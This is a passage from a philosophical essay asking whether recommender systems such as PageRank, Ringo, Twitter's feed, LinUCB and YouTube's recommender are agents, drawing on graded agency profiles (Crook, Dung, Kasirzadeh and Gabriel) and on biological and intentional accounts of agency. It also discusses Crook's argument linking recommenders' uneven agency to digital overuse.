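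The procedure has trouble when two agents share a goal. When Kenton and colleagues tried it on a human and a robot working for the same result, it wrongly assigned all their decisions to a single agent. The same could happen at YouTube if engineers revise the software and the learner adjusts its parameters, both to increase viewing time. To separate them, an experimenter would need a change that affects them differently. If longer viewing began to cost the company money, for example, the engineers would presumably change the reward, but the learner would keep trying to increase viewing time until they did.

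## Agency as a matter of degree

By the causal test, the learning processes behind LinUCB and YouTube's recommender are both agents. Yet LinUCB adjusts a few numbers for each article, while YouTube's learner trains a neural network to choose among millions of videos. Some philosophers and computer scientists think "agent or not" is the wrong question about such systems. They think agency has several components, and that it is more useful to know how much of each a system has. They call this description the system's profile.

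The idea that agency comes in degrees is older than the current interest in AI agents. Stuart Russell told Scientific American that people in AI had "for decades, viewed all systems as agents", some of them very simple. In 2008 the sociologist Werner Rammert proposed a "gradual and multi-level model of agency", in a passage quoted in *Extended Creativity* (2025). He wanted to avoid choosing between reserving agency for humans and treating all agency as alike.

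Longin (2020), in *Towards a Middle-Ground Theory of Agency for Artificial Intelligence*, arranged existing theories of agency on a scale. The traditional philosophical account, in which an agent acts because of its own beliefs and desires, is at the top. He thought no AI system of the time met it. The account at the bottom requires only that an agent be distinct from its surroundings and act on them in line with a goal, and he thought every AI system met that.

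For the middle level, he suggested an ability that young children have before they fully understand other minds. They can tell what goal a movement is directed at and keep track of which objects someone has come across and where. Software that follows rules written for a set task, such as issuing recommendations, does not reach this level. Learning software usually doesn't either, because it only extrapolates patterns in data.

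All five systems would therefore be at the bottom of Longin's scale. *Autonomous Information Seeking* (2026), a survey, grades recommenders from level 0 (passive rankers) to level 6 (an imagined society of agents), and all five would be at level 0. A single scale can allow for degrees of agency and still fail to separate PageRank from YouTube's recommender. A profile is more likely to separate them because it uses several scales.

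### Crook's profile of a recommender

In *Risks Deriving from the Agential Profiles of Modern AI Systems*, Barnaby Crook drew up an agential profile for a recommender like YouTube's, with watch time as its reward, and cited Chen and colleagues' system as an example. He arrived at the profile's eight dimensions by collecting properties that philosophers, biologists, social scientists, psychologists and AI researchers have linked to agency, then merging the ones that overlapped.

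| Dimension | Meaning | Score | Crook's reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goal-directedness | Reliably bringing about particular results in varied contexts | High | Training fits every action to one measurable objective |
| Structural coherence | Having parts that cooperate | High | Training adjusts the whole network at once for the same objective |
| Learning | Behaving in ways that depend on experience | Fairly high | It copes with sparse data and a vast catalogue, but needs more data than an animal and can't transfer its learning to other tasks |
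| Flexibility | Behaving in ways that depend on context | Moderate to high | It fits its choices to each user, but can't develop new kinds of action |
| Autonomy | Starting actions without outside prompting | Low to moderate | It runs unsupervised, but acts only when a user prompts it |
| Temporal coherence | Coordinating earlier and later actions | Low to moderate | It can carry out a series of actions, but has no lasting memory and lies dormant between requests |
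| Reflexivity | Reflecting on one's own preferences, goals and reasons | Very low | It has no machinery for this |
| Embodiment | Having a physical body in an environment | Very low | It runs on hardware, but has no body to move or maintain |

The high score for goal-directedness can be disputed. Formosa, Hipólito and Montefiore (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence (AI) and the Relationship between Agency, Autonomy, and Moral Patiency*, argue that current AI systems are not truly goal-directed, because they work within objectives that people programmed. Crook's definition doesn't depend on where a goal came from, so under that definition this objection doesn't lower the score. Chai and Railton likewise count a self-driving car as an agent even though a passenger chooses its destination. They add that natural agents can change their final goals as well as their plans. The very low score for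 reflexivity in Crook's profile partly reflects that difference.

Some of the other scores suit a generic recommender better than the one Chen and colleagues documented. Their network supplied candidates to a separate ranking model, so the high score for structural coherence applies only to one component, not the whole system that chose the videos. The network also gave each video a probability without planning a series of recommendations, so even "low to moderate" is a little generous for temporal coherence. The profile also combines the deployed model with the learning process. The deployed model alone would score the same for flexibility but much lower for learning.

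### Recognising an agent and dealing with one

Crook's explanation of how recommenders can harm people depends on the profile being uneven. People detect agents automatically, usually from a combination of cues such as a body, self-propelled movement, behaviour that keeps leading to the same result, and persistence over time. Other properties make an agent hard to "negotiate", by which Crook meant achieving one's own goals while interacting with it. For example, a runner who meets a growling dog may take another route.

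The dog is easy to recognise as an agent and also hard to deal with. A recommender doesn't look like an agent, because it has no body and does nothing unprompted, but it learns, adjusts to each user and pursues its objective effectively. Crook argued that people therefore don't put up their guard. One objection is that goal-directedness is among the cues people use to recognise agents, and the recommender is highly goal-directed. Crook can reply that one cue is rarely enough, and that viewers see a list of videos, not the objective behind it.

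A person who fails to recognise an agent is in danger only if the agent works against them. Crook called a system adversarial towards someone if it behaves as if it maximises a measure that depends on that person acting against their "higher-order goals", which are goals people choose on reflection, such as health or a career. An action goes against such a goal if it makes achieving the goal less likely than a reasonable alternative would.

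Suppose someone wants to be asleep by midnight. They manage it on 80% of evenings when they read a book, but on only 40% of evenings when they open a video site, so opening the site works against their goal. If the late viewing serves the site's objective, its recommender is adversarial towards this person, even though nothing in it represents sleep. It isn't adversarial towards someone who planned to watch films all night.

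Crook then gave four conditions for a system's profile to help explain a harm:

1. The person suffers harm from acting against their higher-order goals while interacting with the system.
2. The system behaves as if it were maximising a measure that depends on the person acting in that way.
3. Without the system's agential properties, such as learning and flexibility, the harm would not have happened or would have been milder.
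4. If the person had recognised the system as an agent, the harm would not have happened or would have been milder.

### Digital addiction

Crook thought that habitual overuse of video sites and social media plausibly meets all four conditions. As evidence for the first, he noted that many users say they spend more time on these platforms than they would like, and that excessive use is correlated with poor mental health. The users' reports are better evidence than the correlation, because poor mental health could lead people to use their phones more.

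The second condition holds for some viewers some of the time, but not for the recommender in general. It seems to hold more widely because platforms funded by advertising need attention, and their recommenders behave as if they were maximising something close to time spent. But an hour of viewing adds the same watch time whether the viewer is glad to have spent it or regrets it.

For the third condition, Crook relied partly on a survey of video streaming by Hasan, Jha and Liu, who found in 2018 that using recommenders had "a significant positive influence on excessive usage of video websites". Crook considered the recommenders' goal-directedness, flexibility and learned strategies the most plausible explanation. A direct test would compare a recommender that has these properties with one that lacks them, such as a page showing everyone the same popular videos. If people overused that page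 just as much, the recommender's agency would explain very little of the overuse.

Crook called the fourth condition the "most contentious", because it is hard to say what recognising a system as an agent involves, and harder to measure it. His evidence comes from experiments in which people responded differently to a system depending on how the researchers described it. He called this evidence "merely suggestive", and it may be even weaker, because recognition in his sense is automatic and unconscious, whereas a new description changes what people consciously believe. People also keep habits that they know are bad for them, so a viewer who came to see the feed as an opponent might still go on watching.

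If the fourth condition fails, the first three could still show that learning and flexibility contribute to overuse. But the recommender's lack of a body and of initiative would no longer matter, and Crook's claim that the whole profile explains the harm would fail. Crook suggested telling users that they are dealing with a partly agential system, which should make them more careful. A platform could test his claim by showing this notice to half its users and recording how often users in each group stay longer than they intended.

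### Other choices of dimensions

Chan, Salganik and colleagues (2023), in *Harms from Increasingly Agentic Algorithmic Systems*, listed four characteristics that increase a system's agency, especially in combination:

- Underspecification: how far the system can reach a goal without anyone specifying how.
- Directness of impact: how far it affects the world without a person in between.
- Goal-directedness: how far it acts as if someone had designed or trained it to achieve a measurable objective.
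- Long-term planning: how far its decisions depend on one another over time, or its predictions reach into the future.

Their example is a literature review. With a search engine, a person types the queries, opens the results and takes notes. WebGPT, a language model that could browse the web, did some of this when given only a topic, so it had more agency than a search engine. They also treated recommenders trained by reinforcement learning, which Meta, YouTube and Spotify had already deployed, as part of the trend towards more agentic systems.

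Running unattended does little to make a system an agent in this scheme. Chan and colleagues considered many factory robots highly autonomous but not agents, since they affect only the product they are making. Underspecification distinguishes the five systems better. Brin and Page specified every step of PageRank's calculation, whereas Google specified a reward for YouTube's recommender and used training to find the policy. Directness of impact is harder to judge, because nobody approves each recommendation, but a recommendation has no effect until somebody watches the video.

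In *Understanding Artificial Agency*, Dung described agency along five dimensions: goal-directedness, autonomy, efficacy, planning and intentionality. Efficacy resembles directness of impact, and intentionality means acting for reasons that the system can reflect on. He also described a minimal level of each. A deployed recommender would fall below the minimal level of autonomy because it waits for a request, just as ChatGPT waits for a prompt. It would also fall below the minimal level of efficacy because it only presents options that people then act on.

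YouTube's recommender does better on planning. Dung requires a learned sensitivity to what is useful as a means, and he thinks training on cumulative reward produces it. LinUCB's uncertainty bonus also makes it give up something now for a later benefit, but Li and colleagues wrote that trade-off into the formula, and Dung doesn't count hard-wired behaviour of this kind as planning.

Dung's account of goal-directedness has a minimal level and a higher one. The minimal level follows Dennett in requiring that attributing a goal to a system must help predict what it does. At the higher level, a system represents how valuable each outcome is and, separately, how its actions lead to outcomes, and it combines the two to choose an action. Dung contrasts this with habit, in which a system learns which actions bring reward without representing their results.

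Twitter's feed meets the higher standard because it multiplies the probability of each reaction by a separate weight. Psychologists test animals for this kind of control by making an outcome less valuable and seeing whether the animal stops working for it. The same test works on the two posts from the earlier example, which scored about 0.15 and 0.45. If the company sets the weights for both kinds of reply to zero, the first post scores 0.10 + 0.02 = 0.12 and the second scores 0.025 + 0.005 = 0.03, so their order reverses without retraining.

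YouTube's deployed policy would fail this test. If Google stopped rewarding some response, the policy would keep recommending videos that used to produce it until training on the new rewards changed the policy. In Dung's terms, the YouTube recommender acts out of habit, so Twitter's feed has the more advanced kind of goal-directedness, even though it looks less far into the future.

In *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance*, Kasirzadeh and Gabriel (2025) rated AI systems from 0 to 5 on autonomy, efficacy, goal complexity and generality, which is the range of tasks a system can handle. They gave AlphaGo 3 for autonomy, 1 for efficacy, 2 for goal complexity and 1 for generality. Claude 3.5 Sonnet with tools got 3, 3, 4 and 3 on the same four scales.

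A recommender would score as low as AlphaGo on generality, because it does one job, but its efficacy score could be much higher. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel base efficacy on the size of a system's impact and the kind of environment it acts in. In a "mediated" environment, a system influences the world through people. A minor impact there scores 2, and substantial and lasting change scores 3, the same as Claude with tools. The score for YouTube's recommender therefore depends on how much it changes its viewers.

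They also observe that efficacy rises sharply when a system joins a service with hundreds of millions of users. On this view, Ringo's agency could have grown with its membership even though its formula stayed the same. That makes sense for regulators, who care about how much a system can do, but it is odd if agency is supposed to describe how the software works.

### The other four systems

Crook's dimensions are the most convenient for comparing all five systems, because he has already scored one of them. The scores below for the other four, PageRank, Ringo, Twitter's feed and LinUCB, are my own, based on his definitions. They take into account the learning process if the system has one.

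| System | Goal-directedness | Structural coherence | Flexibility | Learning | Temporal coherence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PageRank | Very low | Moderate | Low | Very low | Very low |
| Ringo | Low | Moderate | Moderate | Moderate | Low |
| Twitter's feed | Moderate to high | Moderate | Moderate to high | Moderate | Very low |
| LinUCB | High | High | Low to moderate | Moderate | Low |
| YouTube-style recommender (Crook) | High | High | Moderate to high | Fairly high | Low to moderate |

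The table leaves out autonomy, reflexivity and embodiment, on which the five systems don't differ. All five run unsupervised but only in response to requests, so they share Crook's low-to-moderate score for autonomy, and they score very low on the other two.

LinUCB gets a high score for structural coherence because both terms in its formula are meant to increase total clicks. The parts of Twitter's feed fit together less tightly, since engineers set the weights separately from the models. LinUCB is less flexible than the feed because it receives only six numbers about each visitor and chooses from a small pool. Ringo's score for learning doesn't depend on whether its stored ratings are part of its policy, because Crook asks only whether behaviour depends on experience. Ringo and LinUCB get some credit for temporal coherence because they gather information that improves later choices, whereas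 Twitter's feed scores each post on its own.

Dung gives a rule for comparing whole profiles: one system has more agency than another if it scores at least as high on every dimension and higher on at least one. By this rule, the YouTube-style recommender has the most agency of the five systems and PageRank has the least. The rule does not rank Ringo, Twitter's feed and LinUCB against one another. For example, LinUCB is more goal-directed than the feed but less flexible.

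The profile also separates YouTube's recommender from the learning thermostat, which the yes-or-no tests could not do. Both score high on goal-directedness, but the thermostat scores very low on flexibility and learning.

### Rough scores

Words like "moderate" are vague, and Crook called the values in his chart "rough estimates". This doesn't undermine his argument about harm, which needs only a large gap between the properties that make recommenders hard to recognise and those that make them hard to deal with. Finer comparisons are less secure, and a result that depends on a single rating deserves little weight. For example, if Ringo's temporal coherence were rated very low instead of low, Twitter's feed would count as having more agency than Ringo under Dung's rule.

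Measurement could replace some of the guesswork. In *Agency from a causal perspective*, MacDermott, Fox and colleagues suggest measuring how quickly and how effectively a system adapts to a change. LinUCB would adapt very quickly, since it updates after each response, while YouTube's recommender adapts only when a new version goes live. They suggest measuring effectiveness by comparing a system's result with the best available one. For example, if item B loses some of its effect on later clicks, showing it might bring 0.19 expected clicks per viewer, compared with 0.20 for item A. If a million viewers see B before the next version goes live, the delay would result in 10,000 fewer expected clicks.

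Efficacy may be measurable too. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel mention "empowerment", which is how far a system's actions can influence what it will sense later. This is close to part of Franklin and Graesser's definition of an agent, but expressed as a quantity between 0 and 1. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel suggest simply dividing that range into thirds for minor, intermediate and comprehensive impact, and they accept that choosing and validating measures is still a large task. Boddy and Joseph (2025), in *Regulating the Agency of LLM-based Agents*, also want to measure agency directly and separately from intelligence, but they discuss language-model agents, not recommenders.

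### Whether the dimensions decide the result

Better measurements wouldn't settle which properties to measure. Dung's scheme gives recommenders no efficacy because they act through people, while Kasirzadeh and Gabriel's might give them 3 out of 5. Crook's scheme counts the lack of a body against all software, and the other three schemes leave embodiment out. In *A three-dimensional typology of agency for advanced AI systems*, Fourie (2026) asks whether agency is moral or legal, individual or collective, and human or non-human. Those questions matter to a court, but the answers wouldn't show how Twitter's feed differs from PageRank.

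Crook replied that his argument doesn't depend on his particular dimensions, because other choices would also separate what makes an agent recognisable from what makes it hard to deal with. That reply is too confident. The gap he relied on is much smaller in Dung's scheme, which has no separate dimension for flexibility. Dung counts learning towards planning and towards a high level of autonomy, but a system that doesn't start its own behaviour can't reach that level. A YouTube-style recommender therefore gets credit only for basic goal-directedness and some planning.

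A better defence is that different purposes call for different dimensions. Crook needed properties that affect how people react to a system, and Kasirzadeh and Gabriel needed ones that regulators could use to judge how much oversight it requires. Dung judges his scheme by its usefulness, and leaves open whether it also captures what agency is. A profile can therefore show how a recommender compares with other systems on the chosen dimensions, but not how much agency it has in general.

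*A Quantifiable Information-Processing Hierarchy Provides a Necessary Condition for Detecting Agency* (2026) raises a related worry. If researchers define agency by what a system can do, they may credit a system with agency because it behaves like an agent, whatever goes on inside it. This worry applies less to dimensions that take a system's internal workings into account. Structural coherence concerns internal organisation, and Dung would examine the algorithm as well as the behaviour to decide whether a system has the higher kind of goal-directedness. Twitter's feed and YouTube's recommender differ in that kind of goal-directedness only because they compute their choices differently.

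### Whether a profile avoids the question

Dung's account gives a system such as YouTube's recommender eight scores, but it also sets a minimum for being an agent at all. Dung argues that a system with no goal-directedness is not an agent, because the other dimensions contribute to agency only if a system has at least minimal goal-directedness. A robot that moved entirely at random could operate without help, but it wouldn't be an agent because it wouldn't be pursuing anything. A pocket calculator isn't an agent either, since describing it as wanting correct answers doesn't help to predict what it will do.

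PageRank is very similar to the calculator, and Ringo is fairly similar. LinUCB, Twitter's feed and YouTube's recommender pass, because each keeps choosing items to get responses, across varied users. The models that estimate probabilities for Twitter's feed might not pass by themselves, because it was the sorting rule that turned their predictions into choices. Chai and Railton note that people don't usually regard image classifiers, or the protein-structure program AlphaFold, as agents, because these systems only predict and categorise.

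Dung's minimum for agency is low enough to include bacteria. *When Intelligence Becomes Agency* (2026) also distinguishes being an agent from having more or less agency, and describes its minimum as "a floor, not a score". But that minimum requires five elements to be at least partly present, and a system can optimise something without having them all. So people who accept that agency comes in degrees can still disagree about whether a recommender has enough to be an agent.

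Different policies may need different thresholds of agency. Chan and colleagues suggest that society could agree to bar systems above a certain threshold from areas such as health care, finance or criminal justice. That threshold could be far above the level of agency of all five systems. Crook's proposal to notify users needs a much lower one, because he wants it to cover recommenders that people don't recognise as agents.

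## Recommenders as tools or parts of a larger agent

LinUCB, Twitter's feed and YouTube's recommender meet Dung's minimum standard for agency, and so do bacteria. Some other philosophers and biologists count bacteria as agents, but by their standards none of the five systems was one. They start from living things, or from people, and ask what those have that a thermostat lacks. In their view, each system was a tool that people used or a part of a larger agent.

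### Keeping oneself going

In 2009, Barandiaran, Di Paolo and Rohde, in *Defining Agency*, went through the definitions of the 1990s, including Franklin and Graesser's, and complained that most of them leaned on words like "sensing", "action" and "goal" without explaining them. They set three conditions of their own:

- Individuality: the system itself marks off where it ends and its surroundings begin.
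- Interactional asymmetry: the system is the active source of what it does, and doesn't merely undergo it.
- Normativity: the system acts according to norms or goals that it generates itself, so it can succeed or fail by its own standard.

A gas in a container fails all three conditions, since the container sets its boundaries. A person with Parkinson's disease is an individual and the source of their own tremors, but the tremors don't follow any norm the person has. A kitten being warmed by its mother gets what its body needs, but the mother is the one acting. A bacterium that swims towards food meets all three.

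Being the active source doesn't require supplying the energy. A gliding bird lets the wind do nearly all the work, and a diver falls in much the same way as someone who has slipped off the cliff. The diver's fall is an action because she changed the terms on which she and her surroundings interact. Barandiaran and colleagues expressed this in three equations, given here without their subscripts:

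dS/dt = F(S, E)

dE/dt = G(S, E)

Δp = H(S)

S is the state of the system and E is the state of its environment. The first two equations are symmetrical because the system and its environment affect each other. The third describes how the system alone can change p at certain times. Here p is one of the conditions that govern the interaction, such as whether the diver has ground under her feet. With YouTube's recommender, the viewer controls the most important condition by opening and closing the site. But the recommender changes what the viewer can choose from, which may be enough for a weak kind of asymmetry.

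The recommender does worse on the other two conditions. Barandiaran and colleagues traced all three conditions to one kind of organisation, a network in which every process depends on at least one other, supports at least one other, and would run down if isolated. An agent is a network of this kind that adjusts how it interacts with its surroundings in ways that help keep it going. A living cell is the clearest example. Its norms follow from its fragility, since some conditions let it continue and others destroy it.

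YouTube's learning process is a loop that looks a little like this. Barandiaran and colleagues also allowed that an agent need not be alive, and that habits or patterns of brain activity might form a suitable network. But the parts of YouTube's loop keep working when separated. If retraining stops or every viewer stops clicking, the deployed ranker still recommends videos for as long as the company pays for the servers.

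Individuality is also a problem. Barandiaran and colleagues thought that a robot counts as one thing largely because its designers and observers find it useful to treat it as one. The same applies to YouTube's recommender, since people can reasonably disagree about whether it includes the ranking model or the learning process. A bacterium, by contrast, has a boundary regardless of how observers describe it, because it keeps rebuilding its own membrane.

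Jaeger (2023), in *Artificial Intelligence is Algorithmic Mimicry*, drew the stronger conclusion that no algorithm is an agent. He argued that organisms manufacture themselves, so their first goal is to go on existing, and nobody gave them that goal. He granted that algorithms can have purposes and even some autonomy, in that they can select among tasks without direct human intervention. But an algorithm "always acts on behalf of an agent", who supplies its objective, its data and the computer it runs on. He would replace the term "AI agent" with "algorithm".

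Figà-Talamanca argues in *From AI to Octopi and Back* that when a self-driving car heads for a petrol station because its tank is low, its software is preserving the car, and preserves its own functioning only because that depends on the car's. YouTube's recommender also helps to keep itself running, because viewing brings in advertising money that pays for servers. However, it would choose the same videos if the company gave all the money away, so its survival is a side effect of its choices and doesn't influence them.

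### Acting for a reason

A different tradition starts from human action. In *Essays on Actions and Events* (1980), Donald Davidson held that a person acts when what they do is intentional under at least one description. It is intentional when a desire and a belief about how to satisfy it cause it in the right way. In his best-known example, a man flips a switch to light a room and unknowingly alerts a prowler. Alerting the prowler is also his action, because it is the same act as flipping the switch, which he intended.

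This gives a neat account of recommenders as tools. People at Google intentionally put the recommender into service, and its recommendations are among the results, even though nobody there intends a particular viewer to see a particular video. They recommended the video in roughly the sense that the man alerted the prowler, so we don't need to count the recommender as a second agent. The comparison is strained, though, because a switch does the same thing every time, while what the recommender shows depends on what it has learned about the viewer.

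Whether the software has its own beliefs and desires depends on how strictly those words are defined. In *Group Agency and Artificial Intelligence*, List requires an agent to have states that represent how things are, states that encode how it would like them to be, and the capacity to act on both. Twitter's feed fits this definition, as it fitted Burr and colleagues' formula, because its probabilities count as beliefs and its weights as desires. List also requires the states to actually exist, and treats an observer's ability to interpret something as an agent only as evidence that it is one. The feed meets that requirement too, since engineers could open a file and read the weights.

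Davidson would not have counted a feed's numerical weight for replies as a desire. He thought that nobody can have just one belief or desire, because each makes sense only among many others. Someone who wants a reply to a message has some idea of what a message is and why replies matter. The feed has none of the other beliefs and desires that would make its weight a desire for replies.

Van Lier proposes that an agent is something that things can be "up to", which is a weaker requirement than this. The phrase comes from the philosopher Helen Steward, who thinks it applies to much of the animal kingdom. An animal has to eat, but it is up to the animal when to eat, which route to take to the food and how fast to go. Van Lier adds Edmund Husserl's idea of "indeterminate determinability". People who know someone well can usually predict how that person will behave, but the person can always depart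 from the pattern. The pattern comes from the kind of thing the agent is, its personal history and its surroundings.

YouTube's recommender had stable patterns that came from its history, and it sometimes departed from them because it made some choices at random. This randomness isn't enough to make the choices up to the recommender, since Google decided how much to allow and the rest depended on random numbers. Van Lier also suggests that an agent may need to be able to do nothing, but a ranker must return a list whenever it receives a request. Her borderline case is the "self-driving laboratory", in which software designs experiments and a robot carries them out. She thinks one could describe it as either autonomous or very highly automated, and the same is true of a recommender.

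Van Lier's other paper on the subject, *Introducing a four-fold way to conceptualize artificial agency* (2023), is more favourable to LinUCB. It separates technologies that scientists use passively, such as a microscope, from active ones, which can intervene in a controlled setting and observe the result by themselves. She argues that "agent" is the most informative word for the active ones. She was writing about basic research, but LinUCB also intervened and observed the result with every article it displayed. By that standard it was actively experimenting on news readers, even if nothing was up to it in Steward's sense.

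### An octopus's arm

Figà-Talamanca accepts that AI systems pass Floridi and Sanders's tests of interaction, autonomy and adaptation, but objects that an octopus's arm passes them too.

The arms contain about three fifths of an octopus's nervous system. Information about an arm's position apparently doesn't reach the central brain. Each command from the brain reaches several arms, but only one arm carries it out. A severed arm keeps its reflexes for up to three hours. In 2015 Richter, Hochner and Kuba studied how octopuses fetch objects. An arm has no bones, so it has to bend at the right point to bring food to the mouth. Figà-Talamanca reports that the arm's own nerves, not the brain, determine that point.

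This is good evidence that the arm is interactive and, in a sense, autonomous. The evidence that it adapts is weaker. He says the octopus "most likely" acquired the movement patterns stored in the arm through experience, but they could be partly inborn. He also reports that the central brain stores what the octopus learns about the things it touches. If the arm follows fixed patterns, it is more like PageRank than like YouTube's recommender, and it isn't a counterexample to Floridi and Sanders.

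The next step in his argument applies whether or not the arm adapts. If a severed arm gripped a piece of food and bent exactly as it would have on the octopus, with the same nerve activity, an observer couldn't tell whether it was fetching the food, inspecting it or just twitching. On the octopus, the same movement would be fetching, because it would bring food to the mouth. The movement has a purpose only as part of what the whole octopus is doing, so Figà-Talamanca concludes that the octopus is the agent and the arm is not.

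He thinks the same is true of AI systems. Without a passenger who wants to go somewhere, a self-driving car's software is only processing information about routes. A recommender's behaviour likewise makes sense only as completing an action that a consumer began, such as looking for something to buy.

Li and colleagues came close to separating a recommender from its readers when they tested LinUCB on a log of past visits, since no reader saw anything that LinUCB picked. LinUCB still learned to favour articles that got clicks, and it would have favoured others if those had got the clicks instead. One can work out this purpose from how the software learns, without knowing what any reader wanted. Figà-Talamanca could reply that a click in a log is just a mark until someone knows that a reader made it. On that view, LinUCB was increasing a count that only people could regard as a count of interest.

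That reply is fair, but it moves the argument from what the software was doing to what its goal meant. He makes a similar move himself. His example of the severed arm is about whether an observer can interpret a movement, but when he explains what the arm lacks, which he calls "functional unity", he describes the ability to both generate and pursue goals. The arm pursues goals without generating them, and he thinks the octopus's brain alone isn't an agent either. By the second standard, it doesn't matter how clearly LinUCB's behaviour shows a purpose, because people at Yahoo chose that purpose.

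### Responsive and contested scaffolds

Figà-Talamanca thinks recommenders differ from other tools. He calls AI systems "responsive and contested scaffolds". A scaffold here is a part of the environment that people set up to help them think, feel or decide, such as a notebook or a social practice. AI systems are responsive because they pick up relevant information and change what they do without further instructions from the user.

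Users and even designers have limited control over a recommender and limited understanding of it, so it can be unclear whose action a result is. It can also be unclear whom the recommender is working for. On a social network, the same recommender serves the user, who wants interesting posts, and the company, which wants information about its users that it can use or sell.

The five systems differ in the second kind of contest. Ringo was hardly contested, because its users and builders both wanted accurate predictions. Searchers and site owners contested PageRank, but the site owners did so from outside, by producing links. Twitter built the contest into its feed by boosting posts from paying subscribers, which served the subscribers and the company, not the reader. YouTube's recommender served viewers to the extent that the videos they would watch longest were also the ones they wanted.

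"Scaffold" describes who benefits from a system better than "agent" does, but it is less helpful for explaining why one system keeps getting clicks when tastes change and another doesn't. Figà-Talamanca uses "responsive" for both a deployed ranker that reacts to a viewer's last click and a learning process that changes the policy.

He also rejects the compromise of treating software as a special kind of agent. He asks how far people can stretch a concept before it loses its original meaning, and would prefer a new category. His argument is less persuasive because computer scientists had already been calling software "agents" for about thirty years, and most of them knew they didn't mean it was like an animal.

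### The company as the octopus

If a recommender is part of a larger agent, it should be possible to identify that agent. It might include the user. Van Lier similarly treats a language model and the person prompting it as one "collaborative agent", in which the person supervises. Ringo's users supervised it a little by rating its suggestions. People watching YouTube don't normally give instructions or check results, so they don't fit the supervising role well.

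The company that runs the platform is a better candidate for the larger agent. List argues that some organised groups are agents in their own right. Economists explain what firms do with the same models of rational choice that they use for individuals, and a profit-maximising firm may fit those models better than any human does. He argues that if social scientists can't explain a group's behaviour without treating it as an agent, that is a provisional reason to think it is one. The argument doesn't extend to every crowd. Treating pedestrians on a street as a single agent, for example, doesn't make anything they do easier to explain.

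A company like Google could also decide to reward something else instead of viewing time, a kind of choice that Figà-Talamanca thinks the arm lacks. The company arguably even keeps itself going in the way Barandiaran and colleagues require. Advertising pays for staff and servers, which keep the site running, and the site attracts advertising. Each of these would run down without the others.

In *I Act Therefore I Live?*, Tomczyk compares accounts of agency based on intention and on self-maintenance, and argues that only the self-maintenance account allows groups, or systems that combine people and machines, to be autonomous agents. List in effect disagrees, since he bases group agency on beliefs and desires. If Tomczyk is right, people who think recommenders can't be agents because they lack intentions can't attribute the agency to the company either. They would have to attribute it to individual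 employees, even though no employee chose the recommended video.

The comparison with the octopus is also imperfect. An arm belongs to one octopus, but Figà-Talamanca himself holds that a recommender serves both a user and a company, whose aims may conflict. And something can be part of an agent while being an agent itself, like the people in List's groups.

Figà-Talamanca considers a version of this last objection. Each sailor's work on a ship makes full sense only as part of the voyage, but someone who knew nothing about the voyage could still see that a sailor was steering or giving orders. The movement of a compass needle has no such purpose by itself. He likens AI systems to the needle. LinUCB falls between the two, since its behaviour shows a purpose even when viewed by itself, but it could never have adopted a different one.

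List gives a reason to treat some software as separate even from the company that owns it. A group's actions depend entirely on what its members do and how they have organised themselves, whereas an AI system's designers only influence what it does. YouTube's recommender fits this description, because its employees' opinions about the videos, however combined, would not determine which one it picked. However, List is mainly concerned with systems that make high-stakes decisions fairly freely in uncontrolled surroundings, such as driverless cars, and he thinks that weaker systems may be best seen as advanced tools. A recommender's surroundings are uncontrolled, since viewers can do as they like, but it can only fill spaces on a page, and very little depends on any one choice.

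### Whose goal it is

Most of the arguments against agency rely on the claim that a goal chosen by designers isn't the system's own. The obvious reply is that animals didn't choose their basic goals either. Evolution gave bacteria their tendency to swim towards sugar, for example. List similarly argues that although parents help to make their children who they are, an adult is still a separate agent.

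A recommender has designers with a plan, and a bacterium doesn't, because evolution has no purposes. But that difference doesn't by itself prevent a goal from being the recommender's own. People have purposely bred and trained sheepdogs to herd sheep, and herding is still something the dog does.

A stronger answer is that the dog has something at stake, because it must also eat and avoid injury to stay alive. Barandiaran and colleagues argue that having such a stake makes a standard the organism's own, wherever the standard came from. Nothing similar happens to a recommender when people ignore its suggestions.

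The problem with this answer is that some animals pursue goals that kill them. A honeybee that stings a person to defend its hive usually dies. Jaeger mentions self-sacrifice in a footnote as an exception, and explains most cases by the benefit to offspring and relatives. On that explanation, the bee's goal comes from what natural selection favoured in its ancestors and doesn't help to keep the bee alive. Jaeger could reply that the bee had maintained itself all its life, so it was already an agent when it stung. But then the bee is an agent because it is alive, and the origin of its goals no longer matters to the argument.

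Formosa and colleagues compare current AI systems to people who grew up under strong oppression, because others imposed the systems' values and the systems can't critically revise them. The comparison supports their claim that AI lacks full autonomy, but not their further claim that it lacks even basic agency, since people raised under oppression are still agents. Basic agency also can't require the ability to revise one's goals, because Formosa and colleagues count a bacterium as a basic agent and, like LinUCB, it can't revise its goals.

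### Goals from learning

In *Machine Learning, Functions and Goals* (2022), the philosopher Patrick Butlin takes the comparison with evolution further. A common view in biology is that the heart's function is to pump blood because hearts exist today as a result of pumping blood in the past. Butlin argues that learning can create standards in a similar way, by preserving the features of a system that had certain effects and modifying the others.

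Something can have a function without having a goal or being an agent, as the heart does. To work out what more agency requires, Butlin starts with Fred Dretske's theory, in which behaviour counts as action when thought governs it. For example, a bird that learns to peck at red pellets has an internal state that occurs when red pellets are in view. Through learning, that state comes to cause pecking because it indicates red pellets. Butlin objects that AlexNet, an image classifier, meets the same conditions. It learns to answer "panda" when it is in a state that correlates with pictures of pandas, but it doesn't seem to be pursuing any goal.

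He therefore adds a requirement. The learning has to be sensitive to instrumental value, so that the system comes to produce an output because of what the output makes possible later. His main example is Q-learning, a form of reinforcement learning that estimates how much reward will eventually follow each action. After taking action a in state s, the learner adjusts its estimate Q(s, a) in the direction of

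R + γQ(s′, a′) − Q(s, a)

R is the immediate reward, and Q(s′, a′) is the estimated value of the best action in the new situation. The discount γ sets how much future rewards count. In the earlier example with two items, B brings 0.08 clicks at once and raises the chance of a click in the next round to 0.15. If γ is 1 and the learner starts by valuing B at 0.08, the average correction is 0.08 + 0.15 − 0.08 = 0.15, which moves B's value towards 0.23. A's value starts at 0.10, and its correction of 0.10 moves it towards 0.20. The learner comes to prefer B because showing B makes a click in the next round more likely.

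YouTube's recommender used a different method, which credits each recommendation with the rewards over the following hours. Monte Carlo control also credits actions with later rewards, and Butlin considers it sufficient for agency even though the learner never represents which situation its actions lead to. So the recommender passes Butlin's test for agency, at least in principle. But nobody has shown how many of its recommendations depended on their effect on later viewing, and any that it would have made regardless of that effect wouldn't be instrumental.

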